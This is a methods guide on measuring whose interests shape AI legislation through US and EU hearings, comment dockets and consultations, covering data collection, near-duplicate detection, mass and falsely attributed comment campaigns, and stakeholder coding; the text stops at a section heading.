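# How to measure whose interests shape AI legislation through hearings and consultations

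## What hearings and consultations are, and what can be measured in them

Committee hearings and public consultations are the main open channels through which legislatures and governments collect outside views before making law or policy. In a hearing, committee members question witnesses, usually in public. In a consultation, a government body publishes a proposal or a list of questions and takes written replies. Both leave public records, including witness lists, transcripts, written submissions and, in some procedures, the text of a rule before and after public comment.

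*How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You) classifies 755,540 witnesses from 74,082 US congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018 by affiliation, from corporations to labour unions. Such counts are of interest for AI because regulators depend on technical knowledge that the regulated firms are often best placed to produce. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies suggesting that this dependence could let industry steer the rules. Counting who spoke can help test that concern if the researcher knows how hearings and consultations each admit participants and what obligations officials have to those they hear.

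### Committee hearings

A US congressional committee holds a hearing for one of four purposes: to collect information and opinion on legislation, to oversee executive agencies, to investigate an event or, in the Senate, to consider a presidential nominee. An auditor has to sort hearings by purpose early on, because an oversight hearing on how an agency buys AI systems may have no bill to compare with the testimony.

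Nobody has a right to testify. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015), a guide from Congress's nonpartisan research staff, committee staff identify possible witnesses and often interview them, and the chair then usually sends a letter of invitation. Some committees try to include every reasonable point of view, while others invite only witnesses who hold a particular one. Under the "minority witness rule", a House rule dating from the early 1970s, minority-party members can call their own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing if a majority of them ask before the hearing ends. They rarely invoke it formally. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) describes the rule as a backstop to negotiation and says that in most hearings the majority invites the minority's witnesses after talks between the two sides. Even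 when the minority does invoke the rule, the chair sets the date and place and chooses whether the witnesses appear singly or in panels, and the committee decides which testimony is relevant.

A witness list shows whom the committee, and mostly its majority, wanted to hear, but it is a poor record of who wanted to speak. If no trade union appears at a hearing on AI and employment, the list doesn't show whether the committee turned one down or no union asked to testify. House rules make the list easier to work with. Witnesses generally have to file written testimony in advance, and those who appear in a non-governmental capacity must attach a curriculum vitae and disclose recent federal grants.

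A British-style parliamentary committee inquiry combines invited witnesses with an open call for evidence. The House of Commons committee that covers science and technology opened an inquiry into the governance of AI in October 2022, accepted written evidence from anyone, questioned witnesses it had chosen, and published an interim report in August 2023 and a final one in May 2024. Such inquiries end in recommendations, and by convention the government replies within about two months. An inquiry may never lead to a bill, so the outcome to compare with the evidence is the committee's report and the government's reply.

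### Notice and comment

Congress often leaves the details of a statute to a federal agency, whose regulations then carry the force of law. Agencies usually make these regulations through notice and comment, a procedure set out in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes the steps. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Anyone may then comment, typically for at least 30 days and mostly through Regulations.gov. The agency must review the comments and may change the proposal. It then publishes the final rule with a statement of the rule's basis and purpose and the agency's responses to the comments. The public file containing the proposal, comments and final rule is called a docket.

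Agencies have a stronger duty to respond to comments than the statute's wording suggests. The Act requires agencies to consider the comments they receive but does not expressly require a reply. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) explains that for decades courts treated a failure to answer important comments as a sign that the agency had reasoned badly, which can be grounds for striking down a rule. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court went further and described a procedural duty to "consider and respond to significant comments".

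Notice-and-comment rulemaking is the best-documented channel for an auditor, because the agency publishes a proposed rule, a final rule and an explanation of the changes. But the agency has to respond only to significant comments, and it can do so by giving reasons for rejecting them. Levin reports an argument by another legal scholar, Jonathan Weinberg, that officials tend to pay closest attention to industry and other sophisticated repeat players even in the comment phase, and that many of the consultations behind a rule are closed to the general public.

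### Requests for information and calls for evidence

A request for information, or RFI, is a government call for written views that need not lead to a binding rule. The best-known AI example is the *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), which the National Science Foundation published on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Each person or institution could submit one response of at most 15 pages by 15 March 2025. The notice promised only that comments "will be taken into consideration" in developing the plan, and it did not promise replies. Respondents also had to include a statement allowing the government to reuse their text "without attribution", so the plan could repeat a phrase from a company's letter without identifying the source.

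In April 2025, the White House published more than 10,000 comments it had received for its AI Action Plan. The comments make it easy to study who wrote in and what they wanted, but tracing their effect is much harder. The government had published no earlier draft to compare with the final plan. When it requested comments, the White House had also already announced that the plan would sustain American dominance in AI and keep unnecessarily burdensome requirements off private companies, so a firm that asked for lighter regulation was asking for something the White House had said it meant to do.

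Some agencies report back on the responses they receive. In June 2026, the US health department gave its takeaways from a request for information on AI. Olsen (2026) reported in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that the health sector wanted the department to coordinate its AI strategy across agencies, support implementation and governance, and help evaluate AI tools. Such summaries are useful, but they are the agency's interpretation, so they are worth checking against the responses themselves.

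The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, consults the public through a call for evidence. Under the European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2023* (2023), this is a three- or four-page document that sets out a problem and possible solutions, sometimes with a questionnaire attached. It stays open for four weeks, or twelve with a questionnaire. Without a questionnaire, people write what they like, which makes their requests harder to compare. The Commission publishes the contributions and doesn't have to reply to each one, but it must produce a "synopsis report" explaining how far it took the views into account.

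The European Commission's call for submissions on its own law-making procedures, for example, ran from 7 January to 4 February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches consultation on how to make EU legislation easier* (2026). The Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026) reports 288 submissions from 27 countries, including 100 from business associations, 65 from non-governmental organisations, 29 from EU citizens, 22 from companies and 12 from trade unions. Business associations and companies together sent 122, or 42 per cent, but whether that share is high depends on what it is compared with.

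The same document changes the rules for later calls. The main changes, according to Verfassungsblog's *Deregulating Better Regulation* (2026), a critical analysis by the law professor Alberto Alemanno, are that the Commission will consult the public only once per initiative, may shorten the twelve-week questionnaire by up to six weeks where a call for evidence has already run, and in urgent cases will in principle replace the full public consultation with the call. Alemanno thinks this favours well-resourced groups that can respond in any format and on any timetable. This prediction can be tested by using the Commission's own respondent categories to compare the mix before and after April 2026. The comparison will need care because the Commission is phasing in the new approach.

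### Why AI policy uses all of them, and what that costs the auditor

Government bodies are at different stages of making AI policy, and each stage has its usual channel for gathering input. Congress holds hearings while it decides whether and how to legislate. The White House sets priorities through plans. Agencies work out how older statutes apply to new products, and the EU, which already has a general statute in the AI Act, is now settling how people should comply with it. All of these bodies are short of information. Tran and colleagues note that AI systems advance faster than the evidence about their effects and that no single body can form an expert consensus, so officials have good reason to keep asking for input.

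Much of what consultations ask about is not law. Besides the Action Plan, the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025) sought views in April 2025 on a strategic plan for AI research and development. CCIA Europe, a trade association for computer and communications companies, has answered a European Commission call for evidence on an AI strategy for the cultural and creative sectors. The Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, of 16 November 2026, invites comments until 15 January 2027 on a questionnaire. Certain organisations that use high-risk AI systems will have to fill it in from December 2027 to assess the effect on people's rights. Comments might change a question on the form, but they cannot remove the duty to complete it, because legislators have already passed that duty in Article 27 of the AI Act.

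US procedures have a similar gap. The Administrative Procedure Act's notice-and-comment requirement does not cover guidance documents, in which an agency explains how it reads the law or intends to act. So when an agency invites comments on AI guidance, the Act does not require it to answer them.

Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register for AI terms and, from 208 results, kept 40 dockets at 10 agencies. The 40 include both proposed rules and RFIs, and each had to have drawn some government response, such as guidance, a white paper or a report. Many had still not led to any regulation, so the researchers had no outcome against which to test influence and only described the evidence that commenters supplied. Because they excluded dockets that drew no government response, the 40 may not be typical of how agencies treat AI comments.

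An auditor can sometimes trace a request made in an RFI response into a plan, and from the plan into a later rule or statute. Other people also shape the text at each stage, so the link to the original letter weakens along the way.

### Five questions, in order

The audit takes the record through five questions:

1. Who could take part? The answer lies in the rules of entry, such as invitations, deadlines and page limits.
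2. Who did take part? Witness lists and dockets give names, which the auditor sorts by stakeholder type, meaning the category of interest each participant speaks for (firm, trade association, union, university, individual and so on).
3. What did they ask for?
4. What changed? Where there are two versions of a text, the auditor compares them one provision at a time, a provision being a single duty, permission, ban or exemption.
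5. Did the participants cause the change?

People often confuse five terms. Access means being heard, whether by testifying, meeting officials or submitting a comment. Representation is a group's share of the participants compared with its share of a wider population, the baseline. Dividing the first share by the second gives the representation ratio, where 1 means proportional. Responsiveness is an observed change in a text that matches the direction or the subject of what participants asked for. Influence is a change in the outcome that would not have happened without the participant's action. Capture occurs when the regulated industry, through its own actions, steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own.

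Suppose an agency proposes that companies selling AI software for reading medical scans must report serious malfunctions within 3 days. One seller submits a comment asking for 15 days, and the final rule allows 15 days.

The seller had access, but that doesn't show whether sellers as a group were over-represented. One measure is the ratio of sellers' share of the comments to their share of the organisations the rule affects. Suppose sellers sent 120 of the 200 comments in the docket, or 60 per cent. The ratio is 1 if sellers are also 60 per cent of the affected organisations, which means they commented in proportion to their numbers, and 3 if they are only 20 per cent.

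Suppose the ratio is 3. Sellers could still have lost, since an agency does not decide by counting votes. Suppose they asked for a longer deadline, an exemption for small companies, confidential reports and a later starting date, and got only the longer deadline. The agency granted one request in four, and nobody could have worked that out from the ratio.

The deadline changed in the direction the seller wanted, which shows responsiveness but not necessarily influence, because other things could have produced the same 15 days. Hospitals may have asked for it too. Agency staff may have realised that they couldn't process reports so quickly. If the rule was a significant one, the White House's regulatory review office would have examined the draft before publication and might have pressed for the change. If any of these would have brought the deadline to 15 days without the seller's letter,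 the seller had no influence on it.

Finally, suppose the letter did change the agency's mind, because it contained records showing that most reports filed within 3 days named the wrong cause. That is influence, and if accurate reports protect patients better than quick ones, the consultation also worked as it should. It would be capture if the seller had instead worked to win a delay that suited its budget and left faulty software running in hospitals. The 15-day deadline would be the same in both cases. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter for the point that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not establish capture. The tests that could establish it need evidence from outside the docket.

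An auditor can also miss influence that did occur. If the seller had persuaded officials in a private meeting before the agency published anything, the 15-day figure would have appeared in both the proposal and the final rule, and an auditor comparing the two texts would have found no change.

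## Assembling a complete record and removing campaigns and false comments

Before asking who took part, an auditor has to choose which hearings and dockets to include, collect everything in them, and decide how to handle copied and fake comments. These choices can change the answer. For example, dropping short comments mostly removes members of the public, and skipping attached files removes many organisations.

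### Deciding what counts as "about AI"

Tran and colleagues found their 40 AI dockets by searching for eight terms. Two were broad, "artificial intelligence" and "AI", and six were narrower, such as "frontier model" and "large language model". They then read the opening explanation of each result to judge whether it was strongly related to AI.

Most of the eight search terms come from the recent debate about chatbots and the models behind them. Agencies also write about "algorithms", "automated decisions" and "predictive software", and the search would miss a docket that used only those words. An auditor can estimate the share of dockets missed by compiling a second list of AI dockets, for example from agency websites and news reports. If the search finds 20 of the 25 dockets on that list, it probably misses about a fifth of all AI dockets. The five missing dockets may also suggest terms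 to add.

Hearings are harder to sort, because titles can mislead. A hearing on children's safety online may spend most of its time on chatbots, and one with "AI" in the title may be about electricity supply. An auditor can keep a narrow list of hearings whose title or bill names AI, and a wider list that adds hearings where at least a third of the witnesses discuss it in their written testimony. If industry's share of the witnesses is about the same on both lists, the definition matters little. If it differs, the auditor should report both figures. The auditor will have to compile both lists from scratch, because the witness data of Ban, Park and You end in 2018, four years before the release of ChatGPT. Committees also print written statements from groups that did not testify. These belong in a separate column, because the committee did not choose to question those groups.

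### Collecting from every system

Most federal agencies post comments on Regulations.gov, but several that receive a great many run their own websites. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of the same name, which contains 42.3 million comments sent to 44 US agencies between 2016 and 2026. Building it required collecting from 16 sources. Twelve, including Regulations.gov, publish individual comments, and four hold only project documents or bundled archives. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and internet networks, has its own system, which accounts for 30.6 million of the comments. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, also has its own system. An auditor who looked only on Regulations.gov could miss every comment on a rule about AI-generated phone calls or AI in share trading.

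DOCKET covers federal rules only, so an audit of state AI rules has to start from the states' own portals.

The next step is to compare the number of comments downloaded with the number the agency says it received. For the agencies on Regulations.gov, Spangher and colleagues' download matched the official totals they checked, but only about 71 per cent of the comments had text their software could use. For the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes a widely cited guide to managing AI risks, the figure was 43 per cent. Official totals can also be wrong. For the immigration enforcement agency ICE, the researchers had about 50 per cent more comments than the official count.

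Much of the lost text is in attachments. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, studied 786,197 comments submitted to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from 2010 to 2022, of which 446,653 (56.8 per cent) were attachment-only. The text box of such a comment often holds little more than "please see the attached file". Many organisations comment this way, so an auditor who analyses only the text boxes will undercount them. The attached text can usually be recovered. From a sample of 1,769 attachments, Fan and Yao recovered the text of 1,634 by extracting it directly or by running image-recognition software on scanned pages.

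The bulk files that Fan and Yao downloaded from Regulations.gov also lacked organisation names, which the site had blanked out to protect personal information. They had to guess from each comment's title whether an organisation or an individual had sent it. One version of their rule attributed 28.6 per cent of the comments to organisations and a stricter version 14.4 per cent, a difference large enough to halve or double a measure of over-representation. Tran and colleagues instead took names from the site's programming interface and searched the comment itself where a name was missing. Spangher and colleagues found the interface incomplete and slow for large downloads, so a sensible compromise is to download in bulk and then use the interface to look up names for the dockets in the study.

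Some comments never appear online. Tran and colleagues had to request 146 from agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that lets anyone ask for government records. Spangher and colleagues left such comments out of DOCKET because agencies release them slowly and only in part. They note that these comments tend to come from security-related agencies or contain confidential business information, so leaving them out probably undercounts firms. An auditor who can't wait for the records should at least state how many comments the agency withheld.

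### How a length filter removes the public

Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments and analysed 2,664. They excluded the 10,452 comments (76 per cent) that were shorter than two pages, and another 582 that had no extractable text, were supplementary documents such as news articles, or duplicated other comments.

Individuals sent at least 8,327 of the 10,452 short comments. The true number may be higher, because the researchers did not know what type of commenter sent the other 2,125, which had a median length of 113 words.

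The published figures show that the filter greatly reduced individuals' share of the comments. Individuals sent at least 61 per cent of the 13,698 comments. Businesses are the largest group in the final set, with 709 of 2,664 comments, so individuals can make up no more than 27 per cent. One of the statistical models uses all 2,664 comments but lists only 26 dockets, which suggests that the filter removed every comment from the other 14.

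The cut is defensible for the question Tran and colleagues asked, which was what studies, laws and reports commenters cite. They point to earlier research that found little substance in comments under two pages. Someone who writes one paragraph about losing work to an image generator is unlikely to cite sources.

It would be a mistake to use the same 2,664 comments to measure who took part or whose requests an agency granted. A length rule can exclude short, clear requests such as "Ban AI from deciding who gets a job interview." It also distorts what an influence study is trying to measure, because organisations with lawyers and policy staff write longer letters than people commenting after work. Nor are individuals' comments all simple reactions, since a language model labelled nearly one in ten of those in DOCKET as technical.

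If reading every short comment would take too long, an auditor can read a random sample. Reading 300 of the 10,452 would be enough to estimate the share that make a specific request to within about six percentage points. If the share is 40 per cent, the main analysis leaves out roughly 4,200 requests, and any conclusion about whom the agency heeded has to allow for them.

### Finding near-duplicates

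Many short comments are copies. In a mass-comment campaign, an organisation supplies a text and its supporters send it in, sometimes with small changes. Exact copies are easy to find. For copies with changes, the usual tool is MinHash, which estimates how much wording two texts share. Take two invented comments:

- "I work as an illustrator. Please protect artists from AI companies."
- "I work as an animator. Please protect artists from AI companies."

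The software cuts each comment into overlapping runs of words, here three words long, such as "I work as", "work as an" and "as an illustrator". Each comment has nine runs, six shared and three that the other lacks, so there are 12 distinct runs. The Jaccard similarity is the number of shared runs divided by the number of distinct runs, which is 6/12, or 0.5.

MinHash estimates this figure without comparing the texts directly. A formula called a hash function turns each run of words into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same words. For each comment, the software keeps only the lowest number. Each of the 12 runs is equally likely to have the lowest number overall, and the two comments have the same lowest number only if it comes from one of the six runs they share. The chance of a match is therefore 6/12, the same as the Jaccard similarity. With 100 different hash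 functions, the two comments would match about 50 times, give or take five.

MinHash reduces every comment, however long, to 100 numbers, so the software can look for comments with numbers in common instead of comparing every pair. Spangher and colleagues ran it on 10.8 million comments, which would make about 58 trillion pairs.

The auditor still has to choose a cut-off, and the choice can matter a lot for short texts. Changing one word in the middle of a 200-word letter lowers the similarity only to 0.97, but the same change in the illustrator's comment lowers it to 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.8, the auditor would treat the two example comments as unrelated.

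Tran and colleagues instead counted the characters one must delete or add to turn one text into the other. Changing "illustrator" to "animator" takes nine such edits. The two comments have 131 characters combined, so their similarity is 1 − 9/131, or 0.93. That is above Tran and colleagues' cut-off of 0.90, so the comments would be classed as duplicates under their method.

Two real letters attack AI companies' requests for exceptions to copyright law in almost identical words, but one comes from a worker, an artist in the animation industry, and the other from the owner of a small business with clients in entertainment. An auditor who deletes near-duplicates before coding the commenters by type can lose that distinction, so the coding should come first.

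MinHash also misses campaigns whose texts differ more. Spangher and colleagues warn that software can make each copy look like a separate comment by reordering sentences or swapping in synonyms, and that a language model can do the same by rewriting the text. The count of unique comments after deduplication is therefore probably too high.

### Counting a campaign

Large campaigns are rare but account for many comments. In Spangher and colleagues' analysis of Regulations.gov, 424 groups of at least 1,000 near-identical comments together made up 20.3 per cent of all comments. The largest group, in a 2017 review of national monuments, had about 98,000 comments.

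An auditor can count every copy, count each campaign once, or report campaigns separately from other comments. Suppose a proposed rule on AI in hiring receives 10,000 comments. A union campaign supplies 6,000 identical letters for the rule and a trade association supplies 1,000 against it. People and organisations write the other 3,000 themselves, 1,200 for and 1,800 against. Counting every copy gives 72 per cent support. Counting each campaign once gives 40 per cent, because the two campaigns count as only two of 3,002 comments. Reporting campaigns separately gives 40 per cent support among the other 3,000 comments, alongside one campaign of 6,000 letters for the rule and one of 1,000 against.

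Counting every copy of a campaign letter makes sense for measuring how many people signed it. A study of which arguments the agency had to answer should count the letter once, since 6,000 copies contain one set of arguments. For an audit of whose interests a docket reflects, reporting campaign letters separately is usually best because it shows both the number of signers and the sponsor.

In 2015 the head of the EPA told the Senate that the agency had received over a million comments on its proposed rule on federal protection of streams and wetlands, and that 87.1 per cent supported it. Balla, Beck and colleagues report in *Lost in the Flood?* that about 90 per cent of the comments came from campaigns. The 87.1 per cent figure is therefore compatible with any level of support, from none to all, among the roughly 100,000 people and groups who wrote outside a campaign.

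The EPA usually posts one sample letter from each campaign, with the sponsor's name and the number of copies. Balla and colleagues found that it was the only agency that regularly labels campaigns this way. A plain download therefore counts an EPA campaign once, while another agency's docket may contain every copy. To compare the two, a researcher has to add the missing copies using the EPA's posted counts, or reduce each campaign in the other docket to one letter. The EPA's label has no minimum size. Balla told Federal News Network that some EPA campaigns have more than a million comments and others a few dozen.

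The sponsors' names show which interests organised the campaigns. Prasad's *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?* breaks down EPA campaigns by sponsor, and its counts add up to 691. Environmental groups sponsored 411, agriculture, energy and other industries sponsored 198 (29 per cent), and unions and workers' rights groups sponsored 10. A sponsor can also send its own detailed letter, so the same interest may be counted twice. One way to handle this is to count coalitions. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, grouped comments into lobbying coalitions and checked by hand, for a random sample of rules, whether each coalition got what it wanted.

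### Whether campaigns can be left out

Tran and colleagues removed campaigns partly because Balla and colleagues had found that they have little measurable effect on final rules. Balla and colleagues examined 1,049 campaigns in 22 EPA rulemakings that began in 2012 or later and ended by January 2017. The EPA responded to the vast majority of the campaigns but cited them at lower rates than other comments. The final rules generally did not contain the changes that commenters had asked for, especially those requested by campaigns.

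The reason is probably legal, since most campaign letters state a preference without adding legal, economic or technical information that an agency would have to answer.

An auditor who drops campaigns from a study of influence because they seldom work has assumed part of the answer. Balla and colleagues looked for agreement between campaigns and rules and did not try to establish cause. They also list cases where the outcome moved toward what campaigns wanted. In 2014 the FCC proposed letting internet providers sell faster delivery to companies, and after mass campaigns against the idea it changed the proposal in the direction they wanted. Campaigns may also work indirectly, by showing politicians that voters care.

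Some also argue that officials should give campaign letters more weight. In *Rulemaking, Democracy, and Torrents of E-Mail* (2012), the law professor Nina Mendelson examines the claim that public comment makes agency decisions democratic. Spangher and colleagues cite Mendelson for the view that agencies should treat individuals' comments as expressions of democratic preference. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, adds that companies pay professionals to draft their comments, so officials should not dismiss a letter from a member of the public for its borrowed wording if it expresses what the signer thinks.

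### False signatures and AI-written comments

Some comments are filed under the names of people who have never seen them. The best-known US case is the FCC's 2017 docket on repealing its net neutrality rules, which had required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. It drew about 25 million submissions. Spangher and colleagues report that organised campaigns accounted for most of them and that investigators and researchers later identified at least some as automated or falsely attributed. The docket would make up close to three-fifths of all the comments in DOCKET, so an average across US rulemaking that includes it unfiltered would mostly reflect that one case.

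The FCC, unusually, cited individual comments by number when it explained its decision. From those citations, Cassandra Handan-Nader, one of the researchers behind DOCKET, recovered about 1,200 links between comments and responses. Spangher and colleagues later matched about nine times as many, including replies to groups of commenters. Both figures are tiny compared with the 25 million comments, so the false comments distorted the count of opinions far more than they took up space in the FCC's written answers.

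More recent cases involve companies that sell AI tools for advocacy. In June 2025, Southern California's air quality regulator voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that more than 20,000 opposing comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. Items on the board's agenda usually draw a handful of comments. The regulator's staff wrote to a small sample of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed sending a message and three knew nothing about it.

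The headline goes further than the reporting, which states that nobody outside the company knows how the campaign used AI. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that the company denies AI wrote the comments but confirms that it offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. It is also unclear whether the comments decided the vote. Insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, but a federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue, and many people at the meeting objected to the cost.

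Ten people in the San Francisco Bay Area also denied sending emails that opposed air-quality rules. The Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) says the emails were sent through Speak4, a platform that also advertises AI features, for a coalition organised by the Bay Area Council. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, supported the Southern California rules, so its account comes from one side of the dispute. Its *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney* (2026) reports that constituents in North Carolina denied sending messages about gas infrastructure that had come through CiviClick.

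The fullest investigation so far concerns Project Jupiter, a planned data centre in New Mexico for Oracle and OpenAI that needs an air quality permit. KSFR's *New Mexico residents say their names used without permission* (2026) reports that in mid-2026, residents of three cities said their names had appeared on supportive comments after canvassers for the project approached them. On 3 July, someone submitted a supportive comment in the name of an Albuquerque city councillor who opposes the project, according to the City of Albuquerque's *City Councilor Tammy Fiebelkorn Statement on Falsely Attributed Comments* (2026).

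The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, then analysed all 17,419 comments. Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments*, reports the results:

- Between 10,000 and 10,600 comments contained the same letter in favour of the project. They came from about 9,000 internet addresses, most of which sent one comment each, and most gave phone numbers from outside the state.
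- About 4,700 comments, most of them against the permit, came from just 17 internet addresses.
- One computer sent 22 comments in the names of public officials, local governments and organisations. Several of the officials said that they had not written or authorised them.

If the two large groups don't overlap, only 2,100 to 2,700 comments remain, or about one in seven. Torrez wrote that the findings did not show who was responsible for any comment or what they intended. That caution is reasonable because such patterns can have innocent causes. An environmental group that collects letters on its own website and forwards them would send hundreds from one address. Nine thousand addresses that send one letter each look like 9,000 real people, but the out-of-state phone numbers are hard to explain if the campaign was local.

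### Whose side a language model takes

A comment drafted by AI is not necessarily false. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up an objection and then signs it has taken part honestly. But if many people get their arguments from a model, its biases could affect the record.

Spangher and colleagues tested this with DOCKETBench, which covers 558 dockets. They gave five models the text of each proposed rule, asked what commenters would say about it, and compared the answers with real comments. Depending on the model, 18 to 30 per cent of the answers matched a point a real commenter had made. The researchers then measured how often a model and a person took the same side when both addressed the same point.

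| Model | Agreed most often with | Agreed least often with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Government (68%) | Labour unions (38%) |
| GPT-5-mini | Government (65%) | Labour unions (48%) |
| GPT-5 | Industry (68%) | Labour unions (61%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Government (47%) | Labour unions (26%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Government (68%) | Expert organisations (40%) |

The models wrote mainly about procedure and cost, as government and industry commenters often do. About three-quarters of the unions' points concerned safety, compared with 6 per cent of the models'. The models also seldom opposed anything outright. Only 5.1 per cent of GPT-5-mini's points did so, compared with 30.4 per cent of people's. Telling the GPT models to write as a union changed their agreement with real union comments by only a few points, though the Llama models' agreement changed by 10 to 18.

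Other human commenters also side with unions less often than with other groups, but the models side with unions even less often. The five models are older than those in wide use at the end of 2026, and newer ones may lean differently. We can learn little from this result about organised campaigns, because their sponsors tell the software what to argue. It is more relevant to people who ask a chatbot what they should think about a proposal, and to officials who use one to predict or summarise public reaction.

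### Testing whether comments are genuine

Writing style is a poor test of whether a comment is false. In DOCKETBench, 65 to 82 per cent of the AI models' ways of arguing and writing also appeared in real comments on the same docket, so software that looks for AI prose would probably flag many honest commenters, including those who used AI to tidy up their own words. It is better to check whether the named person sent the comment or agreed to it.

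The most direct way to check for false comments is to contact a random sample of the people named as commenters and report how many denied sending the comment, how many confirmed it and how many never replied. Three denials out of five replies, as in Southern California, are compatible with a true rate of false comments from about 15 to 95 per cent. Narrowing that to ten points either way takes about 100 replies, so if one person in five answers, the auditor has to contact 500. The estimate could still be biased, because people who never heard of the comment may be more or less likely to reply than those who sent it. Published dockets seldom include email addresses, so an outside researcher will often need the agency's help.

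Other checks need less cooperation. Public officials and organisations are easy to contact to ask whether they sent a comment, and a false comment in their name is strong evidence that somebody is impersonating people. Searching online for a repeated sentence may lead to the sponsor's website, as it did in New Mexico, where the project's site hosted a form letter for visitors to send to the regulator. Submission times can reveal bursts of comments that no group of volunteers would produce. IP addresses are even more informative, but agencies rarely publish them, so the auditor may have to request them before the agency deletes them.

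The auditor should label doubtful comments and keep them in the dataset, so that a researcher can run each calculation with and without them. Torrez asked New Mexico's environment department to preserve its records, set the suspect comments aside, mark them as unverified, and consider reopening the comment period if it could not verify them. The department had already changed its online form in August, according to KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026). In the New Mexico docket, the identical letters alone bring support for the permit to at least 57 per cent of all comments. Without the two large groups, any figure for support would be based on fewer than 3,000 comments.

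## Sorting witnesses and commenters by the interest they speak for

After separating out the campaigns and marking the doubtful comments, the auditor is left mostly with a list of names, such as "Google LLC", "AFL-CIO" or "J. Smith, Toledo". To compare groups, the auditor must give each name a stakeholder type. The usual method is to write a codebook, match as many names as possible to existing lists of organisations, code the rest by hand or with a language model, and measure how often independent coders agree.

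### Writing the codebook

A codebook defines each type, gives examples and explains how to code a name that fits two types. An entry for trade associations might read: "An organisation whose members are mostly companies and which speaks for them. Include chambers of commerce. Exclude professional bodies whose members are individuals, such as medical societies." The exclusion is the most useful part, because coders will agree about Google without instructions but may well disagree about a medical society.

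It helps to test the draft sorting rules on about 50 names, fix the ones that cause disagreements, and then stop changing them. An auditor who keeps revising the rules after seeing industry's share of the total may end up choosing the ones that give the expected answer.

An auditor should start with narrow types, such as "labour union", which can later be merged into a wider civil society group. If the auditor records only "civil society", finding the unions later means going back through the names.

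### Eighteen types of witness

Before classifying any witnesses, Ban and colleagues compiled their reference list from five sources: lobbying firms and their clients in federal disclosures, employers of political donors, federal departments and agencies, a directory of organisations active in Washington, and a list of foreign governments. Together these gave 1,063,223 unique names. The researchers assigned a type to each organisation or job category, then matched the witnesses' affiliations to the list with software and much manual cleaning. They could not classify 23,519 witnesses (3.1 per cent), whose records gave only a name.

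The scheme has 18 types, which the researchers also combine into nine broader groups.

| Group | Types, with an example of each |
|---|---|
| Business | Agriculture (American Farm Bureau); corporation (Ford); trade association (Chamber of Commerce) |
| Bureaucrat | Federal bureaucrat (Department of Defense) |
| Congressional | Congressional (Congressional Budget Office) |
| Local government | State and local government (a mayor); school education (a superintendent) |
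| Research | Think tank and university (MIT) |
| Membership association | Membership association (Veterans of Foreign Wars) |
| Nonprofit | Nonprofit (Environmental Defense Fund) |
| Labour | Labour union (AFL-CIO) |
| Other | Judicial (a district court); lawyers and lobbyists (American Bar Association); healthcare (American Hospital Association); Native American (National Congress of American Indians); religious (US Catholic Conference); citizen (a resident); international (World Bank) |

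The business group makes up 17.0 per cent of the classified witnesses. It excludes the American Hospital Association, which speaks for hospitals much as the Chamber of Commerce speaks for companies. Moving the whole healthcare type into business would raise the figure only to 18.6 per cent, but the same move could make a much larger difference in hearings on medical AI.

For an AI audit, the bigger drawback is that think tanks and universities share a type, so a computer scientist at a public university and an analyst at a company-funded institute get the same label. The reference list may also miss many young AI companies and advocacy groups, which would leave more names to code by hand. Ban and colleagues warn against inferring ideology from affiliation, since groups of the same type often differ politically.

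### Six types of commenter

Tran and colleagues sorted commenters into individuals, civil society organisations, trade associations and coalitions, businesses, universities, and government. They used the North American Industry Classification System, the US federal standard for classifying establishments by activity, to assign organisations to these types.

A language model did most of the classification. Where an organisation had no description, the model searched the web and wrote a three-sentence summary. It then picked an industry code from a shortlist and gave a confidence score, and a script checked that the code existed. The model recorded subsidiaries under their parent company, so a comment from DeepMind counted as one from Google. The researchers then mapped each code to one of the five organisational types.

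The model was 84 per cent accurate on 100 test cases, which is consistent with a true rate of about 76 to 90 per cent. If the test required the exact industry code, accuracy on the six types was probably higher, because a wrong code can still lead to the right type. Of 1,582 organisations, the researchers kept the model's answer for the 953 with a confidence score above 0.9 and classified 54 by hand. The method description does not account for the other 575, some of which may be different names for organisations already coded.

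An industry code describes what an organisation does, which can differ from the interest it speaks for. A law firm has the same code whether it writes for a chipmaker or a tenants' group. The six types also have no separate category for labour unions, so an auditor could not use them to find out whether workers had a voice in a docket on AI and hiring. Spangher and colleagues use seven types: unions, law firms, individuals, industry, advocacy groups, expert organisations and government.

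### When the organisation's name is missing

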